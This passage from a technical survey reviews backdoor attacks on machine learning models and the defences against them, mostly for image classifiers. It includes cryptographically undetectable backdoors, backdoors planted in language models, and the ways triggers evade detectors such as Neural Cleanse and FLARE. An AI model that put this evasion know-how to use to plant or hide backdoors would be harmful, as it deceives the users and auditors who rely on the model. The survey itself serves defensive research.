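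With the smaller subsets in set-up 2, deleting the suspicious samples and retraining disabled the backdoor in all eight cases and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. However, the search was less reliable than the assumption behind it, and its scores in set-up 3 had an AUROC of only 74.4%. ISPL did about as well overall and weakened mainly in set-up 8, a clean-label attack of the kind that breaks its assumption. Spectral Signatures left the backdoor largely intact in three of the four dirty-label set-ups, although these were standard BadNets-style attacks that were not designed to evade it.

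### Backdoors that cryptography hides

So far the obstacle has been a lack of information. Cryptographic results show that a detector with all the information it needs can still fail, because the necessary computation is too hard.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. Undetectability is "black-box" if the bank can only query the model and "white-box" if it can also read all the weights.

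The black-box result applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the key. A defender with white-box access, who can read the weights, might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but would still have no efficient way to find an input that triggers the backdoor. A defence that reconstructs triggers would therefore fail.

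White-box results cover fewer kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues prove theirs for networks with a single hidden layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power.

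| Result | What the attacker changes | Networks covered | What the proof of undetectability assumes | Detectors ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random numbers used in training | One hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU features | Lattice problems are hard (cosine), or the planted clique problem is hard (ReLU) | Efficient ones, even with all weights and training data |
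| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of the fully connected layers at the end of the network | Pretrained classifiers that end in such layers | Sparse PCA is hard; the model classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin; added noise is too small to change those predictions | Efficient ones, even with all weights and access to the data distribution |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers that set the first layer | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and integer inputs | No hardness assumption | All, up to a small error |

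Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether high-dimensional data vary slightly more along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Spectral Signatures also looks for a direction of unusual variation. These backdoors lie in a range where researchers believe no efficient method can find that direction. If this hardness assumption holds, no spectral detector can detect them.

The guarantees are narrower than "undetectable" suggests. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors survive further training, and anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can copy the trigger. Bogdanov and colleagues add that for the cosine networks, a person without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial changes than the backdoor provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

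The proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares a backdoored model with a reference model, which is the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. The reference model makes essentially the same predictions as the original, so they argue that any sound detector must pass it as clean. But ordinary training need not produce models with this kind of noise. The theorem does not rule out rejecting every model that shows signs of it, which would catch the backdoored models too.

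The guarantee is also asymptotic, meaning that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider. In the experiments, the backdoor lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, from 94.3% to 85.2% on average, while noise alone left it at 94.3%. A defender who knew what accuracy to expect could probably identify many of these models just by testing them. The drop was much smaller for vision transformers, at under 1.5 points on all three datasets.

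Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors on ten pairs of backdoored and reference models in each of nine configurations. True-positive and false-positive rates differed by 0.12 on average. Because they took the absolute difference and had only ten pairs, chance alone would produce a value above zero. One detector, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two configurations but did not do so consistently.

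Bogdanov and colleagues do not need an artificial reference model, since their backdoored and honestly trained models have almost the same distribution. However, their backdoor has a different effect, letting the attacker turn any input into a quite different one that gets nearly the same output, but not choose that output freely. Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks, so finding one by exhaustive search would not prove tampering. The hardness of lattice problems is needed only for a second guarantee, that nobody without the key can find the pairs efficiently.

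*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers more general networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for making programs unreadable. The technique is still far too slow for practical use, and the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated code.

All of these attackers control the training process or the weights. They need no poisoned samples, so a filter for training data has nothing to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising the backdoor without detecting it, for example by averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too much noise makes the model useless.

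### What a poisoning attacker cannot hide

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker replaces a function with one that behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger and the same on almost all other inputs. The paper proves that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists for that class. For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, obfuscation makes efficient defence impossible. An attacker who can only poison data has less control than the attacker in this game, because they have to get a model to learn the altered function rather than choosing it directly.

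*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalises this difference as a theorem. Suppose a secret rule decides which inputs count as triggered, and information about the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples. A defender with the same number of examples, each marked as triggered or not, can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker's training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

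The theorem assumes that the defender has the model's weights, everything the model receives as input, and the training procedure, and that the defender's examples come from the same distribution as the attacker's. The theorem covers dirty-label attacks, but not attacks that tamper with weights or randomness, or that optimise the poisoned inputs against a secret key. It concerns only reconstructing the rule, so it does not directly help a defender who does not know that a backdoor exists and has no triggered examples.

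Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on a single position in the sequence, the attacker's models distinguished new triggered inputs from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a random weighting of all 16 numbers, both were about 50% accurate. In that case, the attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

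In another experiment, the defender had to obtain the examples without the attacker's help. The backdoor fired only when a text contained every string in a particular set. The defender used PICCOLO, an existing trigger-reconstruction method, to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by checking whether the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

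## Locating the trigger in the input, and triggers that have no location

PICCOLO, the tool Kaneko's defender used, is one of the defences that try to find the trigger itself. Saliency methods mark the part of a given input that drives the model's prediction. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from the model, without needing a triggered input. In text, these defences search for tokens, but most of this work deals with images, especially patches like the yellow square on the stop sign.

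### Marking the region that drives the prediction

Most saliency defences use Grad-CAM, a method for explaining the predictions of image classifiers. It takes the activation maps of a late layer, weights each map by how strongly it raises the score of a given class, and adds them up to produce a coarse heatmap of the image. On a stop sign with a yellow square, the heatmap for "speed limit" should be hottest over the square.

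A hot region is not evidence of an attack, because every prediction depends on some part of the picture. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, therefore test what the region does to other pictures. Their detector handles each input to a deployed model as follows:

1. Split the picture into segments, run the model on each, and note the most confident classes other than the actual prediction.
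2. Compute the heatmap for the predicted class and subtract the heatmaps for those other classes.
3. Paste the remaining hot region onto 100 clean images and count how many the model now assigns to the predicted class.
4. Paste the same shape filled with random noise and record the model's confidence.
5. Flag the input if the two figures together fall outside the range for clean inputs.

The noise test is needed because a large region can change predictions just by covering the object. If the model stays confident when noise covers the same area, the region's contents must be causing the change.

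On a face-recognition network with a small square trigger, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the triggered images and flagged 0.3% of clean ones. On one of Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, with a yellow flower as the trigger, it caught 85.0% and flagged 13.1%. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the traffic-sign network's coarser heatmaps, which tend to include unrelated parts of the picture.

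Februus, another defence for deployed models, removes the hot region from every input, fills the gap with a generative network, and classifies the repaired picture. It doesn't have to decide whether an input carries a trigger, but it alters clean inputs too. The defender must also set a threshold for how hot a region has to be before Februus removes it. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out that no fixed threshold suits triggers of unknown size, since a high threshold can leave part of the trigger in place and a low one can cut away the object.

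Saliency can also help clean a training set. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) studies image models trained without labels. The attacker adds a patch to some images of one category so that the model associates the patch with that category. An earlier defence, PatchSearch, clusters the training images by their features and uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most affects each image's cluster. It then trains a classifier on the most suspicious regions and deletes the images that the classifier flags. PoisonCAM, the paper's method, replaces Grad-CAM by covering random windows of an image and checking which covered windows move the image to another cluster.

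In a test on 100 ImageNet classes, 96 of PoisonCAM's top 100 regions were real triggers, compared with 3 of PatchSearch's. PatchSearch still reduced the attack success rate from 63.9% to 0.4%, apparently by deleting many images, since only 5.4% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with 49.3% for PoisonCAM. PatchSearch was less reliable across other target categories. When the target was "laptop", it left the attack success rate at 24.5%, while PoisonCAM left it at 2.4%.

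### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the standard inversion method. The defender has the model M and some clean images x, and for each class y solves

min over m, t of L(M((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t), y) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here t is a pattern the same size as the image, and the mask m determines how much of the pattern replaces each pixel. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss L is small when the model assigns the altered image to class y. The second term sums the mask's values, so it penalises large triggers, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) still uses this objective, with an extra term that favours smooth masks.

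The defender has one candidate trigger per class and compares their sizes. Making a clean model classify every picture as a speed-limit sign should take a large change, but a small square is enough if the model has a backdoor for that class. As *BELT* (2023) describes, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index for each class, which is the distance of its mask's size from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation. The defender treats the model as backdoored if a class has an abnormally small mask and an anomaly index above 2.

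*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse's search for a trigger is the same problem as finding the smallest adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a model whether or not it has a backdoor. The method therefore relies on such patches usually being large in clean models and triggers usually being small. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), however, Neural Cleanse recovered an almost perfectly effective "trigger" for a class that nobody had poisoned. The search can also get stuck and miss the ordinary patches it was designed to find.

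Saliency and inversion methods make up to four assumptions about the trigger:

- It is compact. All of the methods above need this.
- It dominates the prediction. Otherwise the heatmap is hottest somewhere else, and covering the trigger does not change the result.
- It is the same across inputs. Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on every image, and SentiNet and PoisonCAM paste a region from one image onto others. Februus treats each image separately and does not need this.
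- It leads to one target class. Neural Cleanse needs this, and in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), it flagged nothing when every class was a target.

### Triggers that break the assumptions

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared four inversion methods that, like Neural Cleanse, look for a fixed pattern in the input. For each of four triggers, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean networks on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored networks each method detected. Its last row gives the number of clean networks flagged by mistake, which was the same in all four comparisons.

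| Trigger | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter over the whole image | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Geometric warp (WaNet) | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Different pattern for each image | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Clean networks flagged | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

TABOR flagged as many clean networks as networks with warped or image-specific triggers, so its verdicts could not distinguish between them. The defender had only ten clean images per class, and Wang and colleagues note that inversion methods commonly use hundreds. The small sample may have lowered the scores, but it was enough to detect patch triggers.

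A filter that changes the whole image leaves no region to cut out, and a mask that reproduced it would have to be large. K-arm missed all 20 of these backdoors, while ABS found 13. But spreading a trigger over the whole image does not guarantee evasion. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks* also tested hard-to-see triggers that were the same for every image, including one kind that limited how much any pixel changed but not how many pixels changed. Neural Cleanse detected these attacks because the change it needed to reach the target class was still much smaller than for other classes.

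Saliency methods have no comparable fallback. Chou and colleagues showed that an attacker can use noise across the whole image to produce almost any heatmap they want, and they placed such attacks outside the scope of their defence.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a geometric warp as its trigger. The warp bends the whole image slightly, always in the same way, without adding anything to it. Forty people who had learned how the attack worked judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine, and they were wrong 28% of the time. For four earlier attacks, the error rate was at most 7.7%. The backdoor worked on 99.55% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

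Neural Cleanse gave the WaNet models an anomaly index below 2 on all four datasets tested, and on two of them the index was lower than the clean model's. Grad-CAM heatmaps of triggered images looked like those of a clean model. WaNet also defeated Spectral Signatures on CIFAR-10, where the scores of clean and poisoned samples overlapped completely.

Warping alone did not evade Neural Cleanse. When Nguyen and Tran trained a model in the usual way on warped images, it learned small pixel-level side effects of the warping, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor by recovering a pattern of a few scattered dots. To avoid this, they changed the training so that the model learned to ignore other warps. This requires control of training, so the evasion result does not carry over to an attacker who can only contribute poisoned images. The evasion is also less complete than the original tests suggest,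 since ABS and DeepInspect each caught 11 of the 20 networks with warping backdoors in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

**Sample-specific triggers.** If every image gets its own pattern, a search for one pattern that works on all of them is likely to fail. Together, the four inversion methods detected fewer of these backdoors than of any other kind, and none found more than 4 of the 20. *INK* (2023) reports the same weakness in Neural Cleanse, whose anomaly index for a sample-specific attack was close to that of a clean model.

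Februus does not assume a shared pattern, but it also performed poorly against sample-specific triggers. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, tested it with two newer versions of Grad-CAM. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after repair was 68.1% with one version and 35.9% with the other, compared with 11.0% and 6.1% for ordinary patches on the same type of network. The sample-specific triggers were irregular curves and shapes, often in several fragments, so their form may explain part of the difference.

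**Natural objects.** A hat or a flower can be compact and still hard to identify as a trigger, because it resembles things that occur in clean pictures. The paste test assumes that ordinary regions rarely change the prediction when pasted onto other images. Zhou and colleagues object that influential regions of clean inputs can also do this, causing false alarms. In an extreme case from *Pick your Poison*, the inverted "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane. There is little measured evidence on natural triggers. SentiNet's weakest result involved a flower, but Chou and colleagues attribute it to the network and did not try a different trigger on that network.

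**Several triggers for one target.** Saliency can still work when an image contains more than one patch. When Chou and colleagues placed two adversarial patches in one image, SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks, and its heatmap covered both patches 97.4% of the time. Februus did less well against a clean-label attack with a small checkerboard in each corner, which still succeeded 33.9% and 10.4% of the time with the two saliency methods.

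A trigger made of parts causes a different problem for inversion. In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), the backdoor activates when enough of the parts appear together. On this backdoor, Neural Cleanse found many large masks that could push images into arbitrary classes, and its ranking no longer singled out the target class.

### What a repair in the wrong place costs

A defence that edits the input can reduce accuracy on inputs that have no trigger. Sun and colleagues tested a backdoored face-recognition model that classified 95.5% of clean photographs correctly without a defence. After Februus had processed the photographs, accuracy fell to 65.5% or 63.1%, depending on the saliency method. Accuracy on triggered photographs after processing was about 89%. The likely reason is that Februus edits the region that the saliency map scores highest, which is the patch in a triggered photograph and the face in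 a clean one.

These figures are Februus's best among the thresholds tried, because Sun and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest combined accuracy on clean and triggered images. The loss also depends on the network. With VGG-16, an older design, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 81.3% or 80.5%.

PatchCleanser, which covers parts of the image with rectangular masks and compares the predictions, has a similar trade-off. The original version kept 89.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images but left the attack success rate at 55.0%. A variant by Sun and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to 1.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 57.6%.

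Sun and colleagues' own method hides random parts of the picture, has a pretrained network restore them, and looks for places where the restoration differs from the original or changes the predicted label. It then replaces only those places. On the face model, clean accuracy stayed at about 91%, but on 100 classes of ImageNet it fell from 82.3% to 69.5% with the larger restoration network and to 59.0% with the smaller one. Models with no backdoor lost about as much, so a defender who applies this repair as a precaution loses accuracy whether or not the model has a backdoor.

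### Inputs that still work after the trigger is gone

A defender who finds the exact trigger may still not remove the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues reported in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (March 2026) that after a repair had disabled the original trigger, other changes to an image could still make the model assign it to the target class.

They first measured the average shift in features that the trigger causes. Moving the features of 100 clean images along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%, so the direction captures the backdoor's effect. They then searched for a small change to each image, found separately, that would produce the target label and shift the features the same way. They call such changes alternative triggers.

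The table gives CIFAR-10 results for two repair methods. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to match a clean model's internal attention maps. With ten classes, chance is about 10%.

| Original attack | After BAN: original trigger | After BAN: alternative triggers | After NAD: original trigger | After NAD: alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
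| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Sample-specific | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues gave the defender the exact trigger and fine-tuned models on triggered images with their correct labels. This reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to near chance, but alternative triggers often still worked. Fine-tuning on the alternative triggers was also unreliable. On CIFAR-10, a new search afterwards still succeeded on more than 95% of images for every attack except the sample-specific one.

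The experiments do not show whether all these changes use the backdoor. Small changes can also fool clean models, and Abad and colleagues do not report running the same search on them. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 63% to 87% comes from what remains of the backdoor and how much from ordinary vulnerability. Some of their results point to ordinary vulnerability. Before any repair, the WaNet trigger worked on only 60.3% of CIFAR-10 images, whereas the alternative triggers worked on all of them. A standard attack that did not use the backdoor direction also succeeded nearly every time on three of the four backdoors.

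The theoretical argument by Abad and colleagues for why alternative triggers exist depends on assumptions about how the last layer uses the backdoor direction, so it does not replace the missing comparison. Searching for these triggers requires access to the model and a separate optimisation for each image, which makes the resulting image changes less convenient for an attacker than a sticker. Abad and colleagues leave open whether a single alternative trigger could work on many images.

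The finding still exposes a gap in how researchers evaluate repairs. A low attack success rate for the original trigger shows only that this trigger has stopped working. A stronger test would check whether alternative triggers are easier to find in the repaired model than in a comparable clean one.

### Inversion in feature space

If many different input changes cause the same shift in features, a defender can look for that shift instead of the pixel changes. Wang and colleagues' FeatureRE does this. It relies on their observation that, in the backdoored networks they examined, some features took nearly the same values for all triggered images, whatever else the images showed.

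FeatureRE splits the model into a first part A, which turns an image into features a = A(x), and a second part B, which turns features into a prediction. It then searches for a mask m over the features and an image transformation F that minimise

L(B((1 − m) ⊙ a + m ⊙ t), y), where t is the average of m ⊙ A(F(x)) over the clean images.

The formula resembles that of Neural Cleanse, but the mask now selects features, and a small neural network represents F, so the change can differ from image to image. To avoid meaningless solutions, the search requires that the transformed images stay close to the originals, that the selected features vary little across the transformed images, and that the mask cover only a small part of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the recovered feature pattern sends more than 80% of inputs to the class. Because it does not compare classes, it can also detect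 attacks with many targets, and it found 9 of 10 such attacks in a small test.

On the networks in the earlier comparison, FeatureRE detected 18 filters, 18 warps, 19 sample-specific triggers and all 20 patches, and flagged one of the 20 clean networks. It repairs a model by reversing the sign of the selected features. Across five dataset and attack combinations, this reduced the average attack success rate from 96.8% to 0.3% and barely changed clean accuracy. These rates are for the original triggers only. BAN, which also works on internal activations, did not stop the alternative triggers.

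FeatureRE still searches only for triggers that leave the image close to the original. In one test, with this limit at its loosest setting, it detected all 20 sample-specific backdoors but flagged three clean networks, up from one. It also needs about ten clean images per class, and its accuracy drops with fewer.

Its main assumption is that the backdoor's features stay separate from the other features. Wang and colleagues tested this by training backdoored models to mix the two, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The backdoor still worked on 93.7% of triggered inputs, but accuracy on clean inputs fell from 94.3% to 87.4%.

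## Attacks that change labels, keep labels or change only labels

An attacker who poisons training data chooses labels as well as a trigger. Most feature-based detectors examine one class at a time, so the labels determine which samples a detector compares the poisoned ones with. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues treat labelling strategy as a separate dimension of an attack. They describe spectral and activation filters as effective against many dirty-label and patch attacks, but make no such claim for attacks that keep labels correct.

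### Ten classes and 500 poisoned samples

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 (1%) of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If the attack has a single target class, that class is "bird". The table shows where the poisoned samples end up under each strategy.

| Strategy | Labels of the 500 poisoned samples | What the "bird" class then contains |
|---|---|---|
| One target class | All "bird" | 5,000 birds and 500 triggered images from the nine other classes |
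| One source class, one target class | All "bird" | 5,000 birds and 500 triggered trucks |
| All-to-all (every class shifts to the next label) | 50 under each label | 4,950 birds and 50 triggered cars |
| Untargeted (random labels) | About 50 under each label | About 4,950 birds and 50 triggered images from mixed classes |
| Clean-label | All "bird" | 4,500 ordinary birds and 500 triggered birds |
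| Label-only | Mostly or entirely "bird" | 5,000 or slightly fewer birds and up to 500 unaltered images of other things |

Most detectors were designed for the first case. The poisoned samples make up 9% of one class, share a trigger, and don't look like birds.

Tang and colleagues found that the features of poisoned and clean samples overlap when a backdoor works only on particular source classes, even though poisoned samples from a single source class are more alike and should therefore be easier to find.

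An all-to-all attack spreads the same 500 poisoned samples evenly over ten classes, so each class is only 1% poisoned and none stands out. SPECTRE picks one class to clean, so it could remove at most 50 of the 500 samples.

### When every class is a target

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studies why detectors fail on all-to-all and untargeted attacks, and argues that many detectors assume a backdoor is easier to learn than the ordinary task. This is usually true with one target class, because the model only needs to detect the trigger. In an all-to-all attack, the same patch has to change the prediction from "car" to "bird" on one image and from "bird" to "cat" on another, so the model must also recognise the object.

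Hou and colleagues compared the three strategies using two attacks, BadNets and WaNet. With one target class, the attack success rate rose to nearly 100% within the first ten passes through the training data. With all-to-all labels it stayed below clean accuracy, and with random labels it was close to zero. A defence that looks for samples the model learns unusually early would therefore miss the all-to-all and random-label attacks.

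With one target class, the Grad-CAM heatmap of a BadNets image was concentrated on the trigger patch. With all-to-all or random labels, the hot region moved to the rest of the image and became larger than in clean images. Saliency defences assume that the trigger dominates the prediction, but with these labels it no longer did, even though it was still a small patch.

Hou and colleagues plotted the features of 2,000 training images at several layers to see where poisoned and clean samples separate, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. With all-to-all labels, the two groups were distinct in the early and middle layers but mixed in the deeper ones for BadNets, and mixed in most layers for WaNet. As in the experiments of Jebreel and colleagues, the last hidden layer may be the wrong one to check for poisoned samples.

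Their detector, FLARE, uses all the layers and doesn't sort samples by label:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and put the activations of every layer on a common scale, using statistics that the model's batch-normalisation layers already store.
2. Keep the most abnormal value from each activation map and join these values into one long vector per sample.
3. Compress the vectors and cluster the whole dataset by density.
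4. Drop the last layers one at a time until the clean samples hold together as one group. Deep layers pull the classes apart, which would otherwise produce many clean clusters.
5. Split the data into two clusters and delete the more stable one, meaning the one that stays intact over a wider range of density thresholds.

The last step assumes that poisoned samples form a tight cluster because they share a trigger, while clean samples vary more. This assumption doesn't depend on which labels the poisoned samples carry.

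Hou and colleagues tested 22 attack set-ups on CIFAR-10. The table gives the lowest and highest true-positive rates within each strategy. IBD-PSC, one of the detectors compared, checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales up some of the model's parameters.

| Strategy | Activation Clustering | Confusion Training | IBD-PSC | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target class, dirty-label (7 attacks) | 0–99.9% | 98.4–100% | 99.98–100% | 98.1–100% |
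| Clean-label (1 attack) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All-to-all (7 attacks) | 0–0.04% | 0.4–15.5% | 7.6–35.0% | 95.8–100% |
| Untargeted (7 attacks) | 0–0.7% | 0.1–10.5% | 3.0–9.0% | 80.5–100% |

FLARE's false-positive rate never exceeded 0.3%. After the defender deleted the flagged samples and retrained, the success rates of the all-to-all attacks fell from 56–93% to 0.8–7.3%.

Activation Clustering missed almost all the poisoned samples in the all-to-all attacks and flagged about 10% of the clean ones. That is roughly 4,500 images, the number of clean images in one class. The retrained models also lost about ten points of clean accuracy, which is consistent with failing on one of ten classes. The method probably discarded the clean part of one class and kept the poisoned part.

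In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so a trigger that degrades the image can have a high success rate even without a backdoor. The trigger of the untargeted Blend attack had a 69.6% success rate on a model trained on clean data. The 63.6% success rate that remained after FLARE's repair is therefore not evidence that the repair failed.

The perfect clean-label result came from an extreme set-up. Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set. A clean-label attack can poison only the target class, so if the same rate applied, it poisoned all 5,000 images in that class and left Activation Clustering no clean ones to compare them with. The undefended model's clean accuracy is consistent with this: it was 84.2%, compared with about 93% for the other one-target attacks. However, FLARE also detected nearly all the poisoned samples when Hou and colleagues lowered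 the rate to 2%, or a fifth of the class.

FLARE also depends on a stability threshold. False positives stayed near zero when the threshold was within the recommended range, but slightly above it, FLARE flagged 34% of clean samples in the clean-label test and 41% in an all-to-all test. A defender with no clean data would struggle to notice that the threshold was wrong.

### When the labels are correct

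*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) aimed to make poisoned samples that would pass human inspection. Someone looking through the "bird" class will notice a truck, with or without a trigger patch, but a bird with the trigger is correctly labelled.

Several automatic checks fail for the same reason, including the retraining test in Activation Clustering. A check that compares each image's label with those of similar images also misses the poisoned images, because the labels agree. The poisoned images are also harder to distinguish by their features. A triggered truck labelled "bird" differs from real birds in both its object and its trigger, but a triggered bird differs only in its trigger, and that difference may be smaller than the natural variation among birds. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports that Spectral Signatures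 gave no outlying scores to the poisoned samples from the paper's clean-label attack on any of four datasets.

Correct labels also make the attack harder. The model can already classify the bird from its ordinary features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Clean-label attacks have therefore often needed a strong trigger, many poisoned samples, or a lot of computation.

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack that avoids most of these drawbacks. It adds the same faint pattern across the whole of every poisoned image. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 images (0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class) made the backdoor work on 95.7% of triggered test images. On 100 classes of ImageNet, poisoning 520 images (0.4% of the training set and 40% of the target class) made it work on 83.8%. Models trained on clean data assigned at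 most 5.2% of triggered images to the target class, so the pattern alone does not explain these rates.

PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector, was built specifically to detect clean-label attacks. It tracks how each training sample changes the model's most sensitive parameters and compares that change with the effect of known clean samples. A score near 1 marks a sample as suspicious. Yang and colleagues gave it a clean set equal to 5% of the data.

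On CIFAR-10, PoisonSpot caught 5% of the poisoned samples and flagged 73.8% of the clean ones. Deleting images at random at that rate would have removed about three quarters of the poisoned samples. The scores of clean samples varied widely, with many between 0.4 and 0.95, and both of the method's automatic thresholds fell within the range of clean scores. Yang and colleagues could not run PoisonSpot on ImageNet because it used more than 100 GB of memory even on CIFAR-10.

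Beatrix also missed the attack. With 30 clean images per class, it gave the target class an anomaly score of 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on ImageNet, far below its threshold of about 7.39. SCAn, which uses the same threshold, gave it scores of 0.48 and 0.31. The table shows the results for detectors that flag individual training samples.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: true positives | CIFAR-10: false positives | ImageNet subset: true positives | ImageNet subset: false positives |
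|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonSpot | 5.0% | 73.8% | not run | not run |
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 15% | 0% | 19% |
| Confusion Training | 0% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| ASSET | 25.0% | 38.5% | 11.2% | 25.7% |
| FLARE | 0% | not given | 0% | not given |

ASSET trains a model to push the losses of poisoned and clean samples apart. On both datasets it flagged a larger share of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones.

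FLARE's failure is the most informative result. FLARE had found every poisoned sample in the earlier clean-label attack, so correct labels alone do not defeat it. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak trigger, whose effect on the features is small compared with the differences between the images. The poisoned samples stay scattered instead of forming a dense cluster, and FLARE treats scattered samples as clean.

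The CIFAR-10 results could also be due to the small number of poisoned images, only 20. This explanation is less convincing for ImageNet, where two-fifths of the target class was poisoned and Spectral Signatures, SCAn, Beatrix and FLARE still found nothing.

A defender may do better by altering the inputs than by searching for poisoned samples. Strong blurring reduced the attack success rate to below 1% on CIFAR-10 and to about 10–13% on ImageNet, while lowering clean accuracy by one to three points. But when Yang and colleagues adapted the attack to blurring, it succeeded on more than half of the blurred images.

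### When only the labels are wrong

A label-only attack leaves every training image unchanged, so searching the images for patches, noise or warps cannot reveal it. The trigger first appears after deployment, when the attacker adds it to an input. Such an attack could happen when a company pays outside workers to label its images, or when a model learns from labels supplied by another model.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) introduced FLIP, an attack of this kind. It chooses which labels to change so that training on them moves a model in the same direction as ordinary poisoning with triggered images would.

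Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced FLIP on CIFAR-10 by changing 1,500 labels, or 3% of the training set. In the truck-to-deer attack, the model classified 99.7% of triggered trucks as deer. Clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

FLIP does not require the changed labels to come from one class or to be changed to a single target class. In the truck-to-deer attack, 1,297 of the 1,500 changes affected trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer", so about a fifth of the poisoned samples had other labels. In a dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 changes affected dogs and all but one of the new labels were "cat". A detector that cleans only one class might therefore find nearly all of the poison in the dog-to-cat attack but miss about a fifth of it in the truck-to-deer attack.

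**Auditing the labels.** Since only the labels are wrong, a defender can check whether each label suits its image. Dey and Islam studied a defender who has the images and their labels but no clean data and no knowledge of the classes involved. They tested two main kinds of check. The first looks at the k training images whose features are most similar to those of image i and computes the share with a different label:

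d(i) = (1/k) Σ 1[ỹⱼ ≠ ỹᵢ], summed over the k neighbours j.

Here ỹᵢ is the label that image i carries, which may be wrong. The second check compares the image's features fᵢ with the average features μ of each class:

p(i) = max over c of ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_ỹᵢ⟩.

The score is zero if the image is closest to the average of its own class, and positive if it is closer to the average of another class. In the version that worked best, Dey and Islam recomputed each class's average without the fifth of its images furthest from the original average, so that wrongly labelled images would distort it less.

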